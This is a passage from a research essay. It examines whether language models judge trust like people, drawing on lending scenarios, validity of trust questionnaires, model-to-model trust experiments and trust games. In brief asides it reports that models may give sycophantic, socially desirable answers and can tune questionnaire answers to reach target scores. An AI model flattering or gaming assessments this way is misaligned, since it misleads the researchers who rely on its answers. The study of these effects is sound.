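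Some of these differences are easier to defend than others. A lender might take a borrower's age as a sign of experience, although the description already includes her level of ability. It is much harder to see how a borrower's religion could help a lender predict repayment.

Yaniv Dover says in the university's statement that the models' biases can be "more systematic, more predictable, and sometimes stronger" than people's. The evidence for the first two claims is better than for the third. Many of the demographic effects among people were large but not statistically significant, as we would expect with only about 200 people per scenario. If people's loans had a standard deviation of $20,000, and 100 people considered a female applicant and 100 a male one, the average loans would have to differ by about $5,500 to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A model has 1,728 runs per scenario,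 or 864 for each gender. If its loans had a standard deviation of $5,000, a difference of about $470 would be enough. The experiment could therefore detect a small bias in a model and miss one ten times larger in people. To show that models are more biased than people, researchers would need to test many more people, or compare the sizes of the effects, taking their margins of error into account.

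Gemini's results are also harder to compare across scenarios, because Lerman and Dover used different versions of Gemini in different scenarios. If Gemini favours older people as borrowers but not as babysitters, the cause might be the scenario or the version. A change of version can have a large effect. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower on a 1,000-point scale than Sonnet 4.5 did.

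Mahmud and colleagues found no effect of gender on liking. When they swapped names and pronouns in the six profiles, so that Dominic became Dominique, the 14 models' average rating went from 4.22 to 4.21. In a separate test, the pronouns he, she and they made no significant difference for an employee called Alex. These results do not contradict Lerman and Dover's, because those concern lending and because Mahmud and colleagues tested the average over all 14 models. If half of the models favoured women and half favoured men by the same amount, the average would not change, but a bank's choice of model would still affect a woman who applied for a loan.

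### Why repetition makes a model look orderly

The share of variance that a theory explains depends on two things: how far the answers move with the theory's causes, and how much they vary for other reasons. Call the second part noise. Suppose half of the applicants are honest and half are not, and that honest applicants score 3 points higher on average. Each group's average is then 1.5 points from the overall average, so honesty contributes a variance of 1.5², or 2.25. The share explained is

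2.25 ÷ (2.25 + noise²)

When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, honesty explains 69 per cent of the variance. When the standard deviation is 3 points, honesty explains only 20 per cent, even though its effect is 3 points in both cases.

In Lerman and Dover's study, a group of 200 people varies in generosity, caution, wealth and attention, while a model's 12 runs on one description differ only because the software draws tokens at random. The t-values in the article's supplement imply a noise of about 0.25 points for GPT-5 and 1.04 points for people. A gap of 1.5 points, roughly the human one, explains 36 per cent of the variance when the noise is 1 point and 90 per cent when it is 0.25. So a model that reacted to the descriptions no more strongly than people do would still appear to fit the theory much better than people do.

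Mahmud and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model agree much more closely than different people do. On a measure where 1 means identical ratings, the average model scored 0.97 with itself across three runs, while individual people scored about 0.55 with each other. Using many models instead of repeated runs of one would help, but perhaps not enough. When Mahmud and colleagues had 14 models from several companies rate the gender-swapped profiles, the spread among the models was only about half the spread among people.

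The experimenter also controls some of the model's noise through temperature, a setting that determines how often the software picks less probable tokens. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a model could give the same answer every time, which made effect sizes impossible to calculate, and names temperature as one of the main causes of such reduced variance. In Sunkavalli's essays, the chosen temperature produced between 38 and 100 per cent of the variation between runs, depending on the model. A researcher could therefore make a model fit the framework better by lowering the temperature, without changing how the model treats honest and dishonest bakers.

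A fairer comparison would set the model's eight averages beside people's average answers, since about 25 people in each scenario saw each of the eight combinations of qualities. Much of the difference in fit might then disappear, as it did when Mahmud and colleagues averaged over about 100 people per profile and found a correlation of 0.98 with the models. The models' stronger reaction would remain, because noise does not explain it.

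Factors other than noise can also lower the fit. GPT-5 is very consistent, yet the regression left more than 60 per cent of the variance in its trip answers unexplained. One possible reason is that the regression adds the effects of the qualities together. Suppose a trustor agreed to the trip only if the person was able, benevolent and honest, and refused in the other seven combinations. Its answers would contain no noise, but the three qualities added together would explain only 43 per cent of their variance. This rule would match the 1995 framework quite well, since Mayer and colleagues hold that a lack of any one quality can undermine trust.

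Psychologists have not settled whether people follow such a rule. *When does competence matter* (2023) examines whether someone's character changes how much their competence matters to a trustor. A dishonest accountant may be worse if skilled, because the skill makes the fraud harder to find. Models might reproduce this kind of effect poorly. In replications by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of published main effects, in which one cause acts by itself, but only 46 to 63 per cent of interactions, in which one cause changes the effect of another. Lerman and Dover's crossed design is well suited to testing interactions, and we would learn more about the theory from such tests than from another demonstration that good qualities raise trust.

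### What the ratings can and cannot explain

Lerman and Dover use a model's own ratings to predict its trust figure, but the order of the questions is a problem. In the theory, perceptions of the baker lead to trust, whereas in the experiment the model states the loan first and then rates the baker with the loan still in its context window. If it has offered her $40,000, it may rate her highly partly to be consistent with that offer. The ratings would then predict the loan even if no separate perceptions had produced it.

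Asking about the loan first keeps the questions about ability, benevolence and integrity from prompting the model to use those qualities when it chooses the loan. The model may then give ratings that are consistent with its choice, as people also try to do when they answer several questions in one sitting. With either people or models, researchers can avoid this problem by predicting the loan from whether they described the baker as honest, instead of from the rating. They can also collect the ratings in a new conversation that does not contain the loan.

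Because the model here is an adviser, even a perfect regression would cover only the causes of trust. It is also unclear whether the rating questions measure the same thing in models as in people.

### Three explanations of the fit

If a model lends more to bakers who seem able, kind and honest, one explanation is that it infers from the description what the baker can do, what she wants and which principles she keeps, then uses these three judgements to decide on the loan, as the framework says people do. There is some independent evidence that models form impressions of people. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) reports that impressions of warmth and competence could be read from models' internal layers with 75 to 90 per cent accuracy.

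A second, much simpler explanation is that the model gives higher ratings for favourable words, such as "skilled" and "honest", than for unfavourable ones, such as "careless" and "deceitful". This would not require any inference about the baker. It would explain why the ratings are so extreme and so separate, because each quality has its own words in the description.

The best evidence that models sometimes work like this comes from moral judgements. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few letters or words in each of 30 short scenarios so that the meaning changed a lot. In one, a man cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", which became "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to +4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to free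 wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) and disapproved of one to free rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35), but GPT-4o mini rated both about 3.8. Across all the scenarios, ratings of the original and changed versions correlated at 0.99 for GPT-4o mini and 0.54 for people.

But GPT-4o mini is a small, old model, and GPT-5 might do much better. The effect also varied between models in this experiment. Llama 3.1's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.80, which was not significantly different from people's 0.54 after correction for multiple tests. Mahmud and colleagues' results are a further reason for doubt. Their profiles describe what people do, such as avoiding conflict until a problem has grown, as well as what they are like, and models still ranked the profiles much as people did. However, another language model had drafted the profiles from a list of traits, so the clues were probably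 clearer than in real life.

Conversely, a change in a prompt that should not matter can dramatically change a model's answers. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) collects such cases, including changes in formatting. Running one description 12 times does not reveal this problem, because all 12 runs share the same wording. To detect it, researchers would have to describe the honest baker in a dozen different ways.

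The third explanation is that the model recalls the theory. Models have probably been trained on many textbooks and articles that apply the famous 1995 framework, so a model that recognizes an experiment on trust could give the answer the theory predicts. Lerman and Dover's finding that the theory fits better in scenarios common in the literature supports this explanation. So does its better fit to newer models, which may have learned more of the literature. But newer models are also better at understanding descriptions, which could explain the better fit. And researchers may have favoured certain scenarios because ability, benevolence and integrity obviously matter in them, so that any sensible trustor would fit the theory more closely there.

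The existing results therefore cannot show which of the three explanations is correct. *Representation Without Control* (2026) makes the same point about a pattern in how people gamble after losses. It argues that prompts could lead a model to reproduce this pattern even without an internal version of the accounting thought to cause it in people.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Two changes to the loan scenario would help considerably. The first reverses a sentence's meaning by reordering its words, as Schröder and colleagues did. For example, "when money is short, he pays his suppliers before himself" becomes "when money is short, he pays himself before his suppliers". The second keeps the borrower the same but makes one of his qualities irrelevant. The bank collects every repayment automatically from an account he cannot touch, so his honesty no longer affects whether the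 bank gets its money back, though his skill at running the business still does.

| Change | Three-part judgement | Words turned into numbers | Recall of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pays himself first | Loan falls | Loan hardly changes | Loan falls |
| The bank collects repayments automatically | Honesty matters less than before | Honesty matters as much as before | Honesty matters as much as before |

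Each explanation makes a different pair of predictions, so both changes would be needed. Researchers should use many wordings of each description and put the loan question and the rating questions in separate conversations. They would also need several hundred people to answer the same questions, partly to check that people give less weight to honesty when it can't affect repayment.

A model that had learned Mayer and colleagues' full theory, which covers controls and perceived risk as well as the three qualities, might apply it correctly to the automatic repayments. It would then still be hard to tell whether the model was using judgement or recall. A loan officer who once took a course in organizational psychology might apply the theory too, and we would not say that the officer was only reciting. To distinguish judgement from recall in such a model, researchers would have to examine how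 it computes its answer about the loan.

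## Whether trust questionnaires measure the same thing in models as in people

Lerman and Dover asked models and people to rate ability, benevolence and integrity with the same questions. Comparing the answers makes sense only if the questions actually measure those three qualities in both groups.

### The parts of construct validity

Psychologists judge construct validity by collecting several kinds of evidence. Content validity means the questions cover the quality they are meant to measure. A trust questionnaire that asked only about a manager's competence would leave out the willingness to be vulnerable, which is trust itself in the 1995 definition. Convergent validity means different measures of the same quality agree, so employees who score high on one trust questionnaire should also score high on another. Discriminant validity means measures of different qualities do not agree too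 closely. If employees always gave a manager the same score for ability and integrity, the two scales would in effect be one. Predictive validity means scores predict conduct, so a supervisor who reports high trust in a subordinate should delegate more to that subordinate.

All of this requires reliability, which is the consistency of a measure. Lin (2027) states in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a measure's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. A trust scale with a reliability of 0.40 could correlate with delegation at 0.63 at most, however closely trust and delegation were connected.

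Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the items relate to the underlying quality in the same way in both groups. In a simple version, each answer follows the rule

answer = starting point + slope × trust + noise

The slope is how far the answer rises when trust rises by one unit, and the starting point is the answer from someone with no trust at all. Suppose the slope is 1 for everyone, but the starting point is 1 for people and 2 for a model that training has made agreeable. A person and a model that both have a trust of 2 will then answer 3 and 4, and a researcher will wrongly conclude that the model trusts more. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, holds that researchers must show that starting points match as well as slopes before they compare the average scores of people and models. (For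 answers on a short scale, the equivalent of the starting point is the set of thresholds at which respondents move from one option to the next.)

Lin also cites a more basic condition from a 2004 causal theory of validity, in which a measure is valid only if the quality exists in the respondent and changes in it cause changes in the score. Employees can trust their managers, but whether a model can trust anyone is disputed. Even excellent statistics on a model's answers would therefore not show what the answers refer to.

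### How well the scales work in people

The standard scales for the 1995 framework come from Mayer and Davis (1999), *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*. They surveyed workers at a small American plastics manufacturer three times over 14 months. Employees used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with 29 statements: six about top management's ability, five about its benevolence, six about its integrity, eight about the employee's own propensity to trust and four about trust.

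The scales for the three qualities were reliable. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to a scale's items correlate with one another, was between 0.82 and 0.89, and researchers usually want at least 0.70. The trust scale's alpha was only 0.59 and 0.60. Mayer and Davis attributed this mainly to the scale having just four items, but the same four items had reached 0.82 in an earlier study, so length cannot be the whole explanation. The trust scale had better reliability over time. Among employees whose circumstances had not changed, first and second scores correlated at 0.75 after five months and 0.66 after nine.

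The evidence for discriminant validity is moderate. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and each of the three qualities fitted the answers better than one with a single general factor. But the three qualities still correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.69 in one survey and 0.73 to 0.78 in the next, similar to the correlations in Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis.

The best evidence comes from a new performance appraisal system that management introduced between the second and third surveys. Employees assessed themselves and then met their supervisors to agree on a result. Whether an employee had been through the appraisal by the third survey depended on the month they were hired, which is close to random. Average trust rose from 2.87 to 3.24 among the 22 employees who had been through it, and from 2.94 to 2.97 among the 57 who had not. So the score responded to a change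 by management that ought to affect trust. Ratings of the three qualities also rose more in the first group, but these differences were not statistically significant.

On predictive validity, Mayer and Davis cite an earlier study in which veterinarians delegated more risky tasks, such as giving an anaesthetic, to the staff they trusted more.

Most measures of trust have much less evidence supporting them. McEvily and Tortoriello (2011), in *Measuring trust in organisational research*, reviewed 171 papers from 48 years and counted 129 different measures. They could confirm only 24 cases of researchers reusing a validated measure word for word. Dietz and Den Hartog, in *Measuring Trust Inside Organisations*, analysed the content of fourteen measures and found inconsistencies in whom the respondent was supposed to trust. An employee who trusts her supervisor but not the board may answer quite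 differently depending on whether she takes "management" to mean the supervisor or the board. A model's odd score on a trust questionnaire may therefore result from flaws in the questionnaire.

### Why a model's answers may mean something else

The questionnaire may have been in a model's training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used inventories. The models could recall items accurately, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. Mayer and Davis's scales have been in print since 1999, so they are probably in the training data too. A model that recognizes four statements as a trust scale can answer them consistently even if it has no trust for the scale to measure.

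A model can recognize what a questionnaire measures without remembering its exact wording. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers to four questionnaires on values and personality with profiles based on how likely the models were to generate particular responses. The two methods ranked the models' values and traits quite differently. One proposed reason is that the questionnaire items make their purpose obvious, so models can give the answer that looks best.

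A second problem is that models may agree with a statement whatever it says. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier test in which three models tended to agree with both the statements on a personality inventory and their opposites, which shifted scores by up to 1.5 points. Trust scales often include reversed items, such as a statement that the respondent has doubts about a partner, partly to guard against this. But a model that strongly agrees with everything then gets the same middle score as a model that has no opinion. Reversed items also don't prevent a model from choosing the socially desirable answer each time, since it can agree that it relies on its partner and disagree that it has doubts. The same paper describes another experiment in which models' answers moved towards the socially desirable end by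 up to 1.2 standard deviations as the models answered more items.

Models' answers also change with details that should not matter. Lin reports that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences of GPT models, and that personality profiles changed when researchers listed the answer options in reverse order. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models with 263 Lithuanian employees on workplace questionnaires. Switching between Lithuanian and English moved the models' average answers by 0.26 points, about five times the difference between repeated runs. For comparison, the new appraisal system raised trust at the plastics company by a little under 0.4 points. A researcher who gave a trust scale to models in one language and to people in another could mistake a translation effect for a difference in trust of about that size.

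The last problem is that it is unclear who the respondent is when a model answers a questionnaire, whereas an employee who answers twice is the same person both times. Lin describes a study in which GPT-3.5's personality scores stayed stable for about four months, yet prompts that assigned it a character could shift them. The stable scores may describe the model, or only how it answers without an assigned character. This difference matters a lot for a trust scale because companies nearly always assign the model a character.

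### Where the good statistics come from

Some studies nevertheless find that human questionnaires work well on certain models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reviews earlier work in which an anxiety test was acceptably reliable for six of 12 models, and a personality test was both reliable and valid for eight of 18. To interpret these results, we need to know why the answers differed, because alpha and factor analysis both depend on some respondents scoring higher than others. Employees' scores vary naturally, but repeated runs of one model hardly differ unless the researcher introduces variation.

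Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, created differences between runs of the same model by choosing the first answer at random. They used 13 items on whether Amazon's product recommendations are useful and easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy from Amazon again. In each run, the software picked an item and a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the remaining items one at a time, with all the previous answers in view. They did this 500 times with each of four models and also surveyed 248 people.

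Three of the four models did well by the usual standards. GPT-4o's alphas were 0.91 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 for people. Only Llama 2 fell short, with an alpha of 0.41 for buying intentions. The items also formed three distinct groups, as they should. But a model will also produce a high alpha if it merely keeps its later answers consistent with a random first answer, such as by following a 2 with more low numbers. This explains less of the separation between groups (discriminant validity), because it would have pushed all three groups up and down together. The models' answers therefore seem at least to reflect which items belong together.

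The models also differed from people in what predicted buying. For people, ease of use had a weight of 0.65 and usefulness had a weight of 0.22, while for GPT-4o the weights were 0.30 and 0.46. Li and colleagues count this as agreement with people because all the weights are positive and significant. That standard seems generous, since few psychologists would say that people and models trusted in the same way if people relied mainly on integrity and models mainly on ability.

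In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave models short biographies of characters, some with an added description of a psychological tendency, and asked whether statements from a long clinical inventory, the MMPI-2, were true of the character. Each statement was sent separately, so models could not inflate the results by matching their earlier answers. Cronbach's alphas were still mostly around 0.8, about the same as in people. In large models trained to follow instructions, a strong description of a tendency moved the matching score in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases. The inventory's built-in checks for unreliable answers also flagged Falcon-7B, which had answered "true" 96 per cent of the time.

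This is good evidence that the scales can measure something in models, but they measure the character described in the prompt. A model told that someone has intrusive thoughts correctly marks the statements about obsession as true. Similarly, if we told a model that it trusts its colleague deeply, its trust score would go up. That score would reflect the instruction, which is useful for simulating a trusting employee, but it would not measure how far the model trusts anyone without that instruction.

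The remaining option is to compare many models, which comes closest to a survey of many people. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time. A single dimension accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models, and 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with it at more than 0.5 in absolute size. That is more overlap than there should be if the questionnaires measured 45 different things. Models from the same company could be far apart on this dimension. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 and GPT-5.4-Pro scored −10.34, on a range with an upper end of about 8.

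To find out what this dimension was, Plisiecki and colleagues had psychology students rate 300 of the items. Models high on the dimension tended to agree more with items about inner experience and less with socially desirable ones. This explanation is partial, since the ratings explained only 22.1 per cent of the differences between items. It still raises a serious concern for trust questionnaires, which often include items about whether the respondent feels secure or worried. A model that avoids claiming feelings may score low on such items for reasons unrelated to its partner.

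A dimension on which models differ might not be psychological. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in models' scores on ability tests appeared to be a proxy for model size, which has no counterpart among employees.

High alphas are therefore weak evidence that a trust scale is valid for models. The personality test with the 1.5-point agreement bias had high alphas, even though the answers did not form the five traits the test is supposed to measure.

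### Knowing about trust

A model could also answer a trust questionnaire well because it understands trust between other people. In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) tested this understanding in a pilot study of four models, including GPT-4o. The models read a series of conversations between a professor and someone who hoped to do a PhD with him. After each conversation, the models described both people's goals, assessed the trust between them and suggested how to improve it. The system prompt supplied a definition of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory.

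GPT-4o's assessments were sensible. It described trust as growing when Alex returned with a better proposal, moderately strong when the professor gave him a specialized task, and strained when he missed a second deadline without asking for help. It attributed the strain to the professor's doubts about Alex's competence rather than Alex's willingness. It also incorrectly reported that the professor had asked for a clear methodology.

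The study had no human comparison, and its prompt told the models which factors to look for, so we cannot say how accurate they were. But it illustrates how a model could complete Mayer and Davis's scales on the professor's behalf and get a plausible score without trusting anyone. A model answering in its own name might use the same knowledge to work out what a trusting respondent would say. The pilot also had a familiar problem with question content. One question asked how "the trustee" could improve trust without saying which person that was, and the models varied in whether they answered for one person or both.

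### A direct comparison of stated trust and behaviour

If a questionnaire measures a model's trust, its scores should rise and fall with behaviour that depends on trust. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3. In each conversation, two copies of the same model played the trustor and the trustee.

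Buyl and colleagues tried to build trust in three ways. In the first, the trustee made small talk with the trustor for three rounds, following one of eight sets of instructions, such as to be funny or to offer compliments. In the second, the trustor's context contained one of six prewritten conversations, for instance between two partners planning a podcast. In the third, the trustor received one of five system prompts about the trustee, most of which described an existing relationship between the two. They also combined these five system prompts with small talk, for a total of 24 configurations.

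They then measured trust in three ways:

- **Stated trust.** The trustee asked 18 questions adapted from Rempel's trust scale, which psychologists designed for couples. Six concern dependability, six faith in the partner's future conduct and six predictability. The trustor answered from 1 to 7.
- **Investment.** The trustor decided how much money to hand over or whether to cooperate in 12 games, each with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000.
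- **Persuasion.** The trustee argued against the trustor's usual answer to 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons of politicians. Buyl and colleagues counted how often the trustor changed its answer. The argument on each question was identical in every configuration, so only the relationship differed.

Small talk greatly raised GPT-4o's ratings of its faith in its partner. It also raised Gemini's ratings of faith and predictability, but barely changed DeepSeek's answers. In the games, the three methods mostly raised Gemini's investments but lowered DeepSeek's at higher stakes. The results were most consistent for persuasion. Small talk alone, though unrelated to either subject, raised the rate at which models changed their answers by about 17 percentage points on the contentious questions and 8 on the politicians.

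Buyl and colleagues then checked whether the configurations that raised one measure also raised the others. The two persuasion tasks correlated at 0.88. The three parts of the trust scale correlated with one another at 0.34 to 0.64, and investments at the three budgets at 0.18 to 0.52. All nine correlations between stated trust and investment were negative. Most were small, but faith and investment at medium stakes correlated at −0.54. Stated trust predicted persuasion hardly any better, with correlations between −0.34 and 0.13. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models about their trust in each other may be misleading.

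### What the negative correlation means

The negative correlation (−0.54) between how much models say they trust their partners and how much they invest may not hold within any one model. Each data point is a configuration, with results averaged over three models. The rise in faith came from GPT-4o and Gemini, while DeepSeek became more cautious with money.

The configurations also fall into four groups. Averaging Buyl and colleagues' published figures within each group gives these changes, in percentage points:

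| Way of building trust | Configurations | Stated faith | Investment, $1,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 8 | +10.5 | −2.9 |
| Prewritten conversation | 6 | +8.8 | +4.5 |
| System prompt | 5 | +3.3 | +10.0 |
| System prompt and small talk | 5 | +10.0 | −0.2 |

Small talk raises stated faith but not investment, and a system prompt does the opposite. This contrast produces nearly all of the negative correlation between faith and investment, which shrinks to about −0.10 if we subtract each group's average from its members' scores. Among the eight styles of small talk, for example, there is little sign that the ones that inspired the most faith also discouraged the trustor from investing. The correlation between the two persuasion tasks is still about 0.88 after the same subtraction, so that result is much more reliable.

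Politeness and caution could explain the contrast. A stranger who chats pleasantly for three rounds and then asks for $1,000 resembles a swindler, and a sensible person might be polite about the stranger's character but keep the money. The partner itself asks the questions about faith, which also encourages politeness. Buyl and colleagues suspect that stated trust comes mainly from social cues and sycophancy.

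High baseline scores could also distort the correlations, since a measure already at its maximum can only fall. Some individual questions had this problem. For example, the models gave a high score when asked if they had found the partner thoroughly dependable, even without any conversation. The averages had room to rise or fall, starting at 33 to 61 per cent of the maximum on the trust scale and 33 to 79 per cent in the games.

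The wording of the scale is a bigger concern. Buyl and colleagues rewrote the items in the first person so that the trustee could ask the questions, and some no longer make sense. In one item, the trustor must give a single number for both whether the partner is "not very predictable" and whether people can "always be certain" how it will act, although agreeing with the first means distrust and agreeing with the second means trust. Other items are about past experience with a partner that the trustor has just met. Five of the nine baseline averages were exactly 50 per cent, the score for choosing "neutral" throughout, which is the right answer to a question about a stranger's past reliability.

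The behavioural measures also capture things other than trust. In one game, the trustor divides a sum with its partner, which measures generosity. Some of the system prompts nearly order the trustor to change its mind. One describes it as "open to persuasion", and another instructs it to learn from a more experienced partner. The latter raised persuasion more than any other system prompt used without small talk. Small talk had a large effect without any such instruction, but there was no unfriendly or purely neutral conversation to compare it with, so we can't tell whether friendliness made the models easier to persuade or whether any conversation would have.

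### The same gap in people

People's stated trust can also differ from the trust they show in their behaviour. In an experiment with students, Glaeser and colleagues (2000) found that standard survey questions about trust predicted the students' trustworthiness much better than their trust in others. Buyl and colleagues cite this study and a 2018 reinvestigation by Aksoy and colleagues as evidence that social scientists still disagree about how well survey and behavioural measures of trust match. In Colquitt and colleagues' meta-analysis of employees, trust predicted risk taking moderately well, but the scales measured trust in one particular person. Questions about people in general should predict behaviour towards a particular partner less well.

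So a weak link between what models say and what they do would not make them unlike people. A clearly negative link would, but Buyl and colleagues' figures do not establish one. The figures also measure something different from the human studies, which test whether individuals who report more trust take more risks. In an equivalent study of people, researchers would befriend groups of volunteers in 24 different ways and compare the groups' averages. In people too, small talk might well increase warmth towards a stranger without making them more willing to part with $1,000.

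Buyl and colleagues show that convergent validity is missing where we would most expect it. None of the scale's three parts rose with investment at any of the three budgets, whereas the results of two quite different tests of persuasion agreed closely. The questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for directly testing whether an agent will hand over money or give up a correct answer. This is true whether the problem lies with the models or with a scale written for couples.

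A trust questionnaire may still work on models. None of these studies tested Mayer and Davis's scales for measurement invariance between models and people. Researchers could do so by giving many models and several hundred people the same record of a colleague's work, then adding one event, such as a broken promise or a serious technical error. If the scales measure the same things in both groups, the broken promise should lower the integrity ratings, the technical error should lower the ability ratings, and the answers to each item should change by about the same amount in models as in people. The trust score should then predict how much of the next task each respondent hands over to the colleague. Until a scale passes a test like this, researchers won't know whether a score of 4 out of 5 indicates the same level of trust in a model as in an employee.

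## Language models in trust games

Economists measure trust by giving people money and observing what they do with it, instead of asking them how much they trust someone, as psychologists do. Their standard experiment is the trust game, introduced in Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995). Researchers have run it on language models since 2022. Choices about money avoid many of the problems with questionnaires, but they are not a pure measure of trust either.

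### How the game works

Two strangers each start with $10. The trustor can send the trustee any whole number of dollars, and the experimenter triples whatever the trustor sends. The trustee then returns as much of the tripled money as he or she likes, or none of it. They finish with these amounts:

trustor = 10 − sent + returned

trustee = 10 + (3 × sent) − returned

A trustor who sends $6 and gets $9 back ends up with $13, and the trustee with $19. If the trustee returns nothing, the trustor ends up with $4 and the trustee with $28.

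If both players care only about their own money, the trustee will keep everything. The trustor foresees this and sends nothing, so both finish with $10. Economists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither player could do better at any stage, given what the other will do. If the trustor had sent everything, the pair would have had $40 between them instead of $20.

Most people do not play this way. Cox (2000) recounts in *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* that trustors in the original experiment sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66. Trustors in a second group, who saw those results before playing, sent $5.36 and got back $6.46. The players were anonymous even to the experimenters, so trustees did not have to fear punishment or a bad reputation.

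Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Yan and colleagues, drawing on this meta-analysis, report that human trustees returned an average of 37.2 per cent of the tripled money. A trustor breaks even at a third, so each dollar sent brought back about $1.12, a small profit for a considerable risk. In many experiments, trustors have lost money on average. Ashraf and colleagues (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, remark that people who saw the game only as an investment "would keep making bad investments". Johnson and Mislin also found that the amount people send depends on whether their partner is real or simulated. This matters for models because their partner is often only described in a prompt.

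### Why a transfer is not simply trust

A trustor may send $6 because they expect to get more than $6 back. They may also be glad to give a stranger $18 at a cost of $6, or enjoy a gamble. Only the first motive involves an expectation about the trustee.

Cox separates expectation from generosity with a dictator game, which is the same transfer with no possibility of return. Suppose a woman sends $4 in the dictator game and $6 in the trust game. She is content to give away $4 for nothing, but if the trustee keeps all $6, she has given away $2 more than she wanted to. Only the extra $2 makes her vulnerable to the trustee, so Cox counts only that amount as evidence of trust. The method suits the 1995 framework fairly well, since Mayer and colleagues also require a trustor to have something to lose.

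The size of this difference in people is uncertain. In Cox's 2004 article, people sent $6.0 on average in the trust game and $3.6 in the dictator game. The 2000 draft had reported $6.00 and $5.81, and concluded that the experiment gave no evidence of trust. *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment online with Americans recruited outside universities, and trustors again sent less when the trustee could not return anything. The difference is therefore probably real, but 40 per cent is not a firm figure for people.

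Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, separate trust from people's attitude to risk. Their trustor can take a certain $10, in which case the trustee also gets $10, or rely on the trustee. A trustworthy trustee leaves both players with $15, while one who betrays the trustor takes $22 and leaves $8. Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked trustors how likely the good outcome would have to be before they would rely on the trustee. Someone who cared only about average winnings would accept any probability above

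(10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8) = 0.29

Two other versions replaced the trustee's decision with a random draw. People required a probability of 0.37 when they played alone, 0.32 when the draw also decided a second person's payoff, and 0.54 when a trustee made the decision. The trustor's possible winnings were the same in all three versions, so people seem to mind losing to betrayal more than to chance. For someone who otherwise cares only about average winnings, requiring 0.54 amounts to treating betrayal as a further loss of about $3.90. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found the same reluctance in six countries, including Brazil, China and Oman.

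A small transfer may therefore come from someone who thinks well of the trustee but hates being betrayed, and a large one from someone who is generous and expects nothing back. We need these comparisons to interpret a model's transfers too.

### Paying a model in tokens

Johnson and Obradovich (2022), in *Measuring an artificial intelligence agent's trust in humans using machine incentives*, tried to give OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a real stake in the game. Johnson was the trustee and used his own money. If the model answered B, he would buy a fixed number of tokens from OpenAI to use the model. If it answered A, he would choose how many to buy, from none to three times that number. The fixed purchase ranged from $5.30 to $16.20.

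In a hypothetical version, the prompt stressed that the payoffs were not real. In a non-social version, chance determined the number of tokens after an A. Johnson and Obradovich ran the whole experiment twice, with 110 games in each condition:

| Condition | Answered A, first experiment | Answered A, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, real purchase | 103 | 77 |
| Trust game, hypothetical purchase | 26 | 45 |
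| Chance, real purchase | 0 | 0 |
| Chance, hypothetical purchase | 10 | 3 |

The model accepted uncertainty much more readily from a person than from chance, so a preference for the letter A or for risk cannot alone explain its choices. The claim that it responded to an incentive is less convincing, because OpenAI received the money and a later purchase could not affect how the model computed its answer. The model's only input was the prompt, so the real and hypothetical conditions differed for it only in their wording. Wording clearly mattered, since the gap between real and hypothetical purchases fell from 70 percentage points to 29 when Johnson and Obradovich made the questions more uniform and automated the procedure for the second experiment.

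The size of the purchase had no detectable effect. This isn't strong evidence against trust, because the possible gain and loss grew together, and a trustor who cared only about average winnings would make the same choice at every level. But Mayer and colleagues expect a trustor to compare trust with risk, so higher stakes might have produced some reluctance. The trustee was also the user who wrote the prompt, so the model may have answered A because it was trained to please users.

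### GPT-4 as a stand-in for people

In the best-known study, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined whether models could replace people in simulations. They had GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background. GPT-4 and several other models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, then played six games as these characters: the trust game, the dictator game, Bohnet and Zeckhauser's trust game, their version of it with a random draw, a choice between relying on a person and taking a gamble, and a repeated trust game. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's trust behaviour closely resembles people's, and that smaller models resemble people less.

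The study counts a model as showing trust if it sends a positive amount, no more than the $10 it has, and its written reasoning explains the amount. This is a low standard, since someone giving money away in a dictator game could also meet it.

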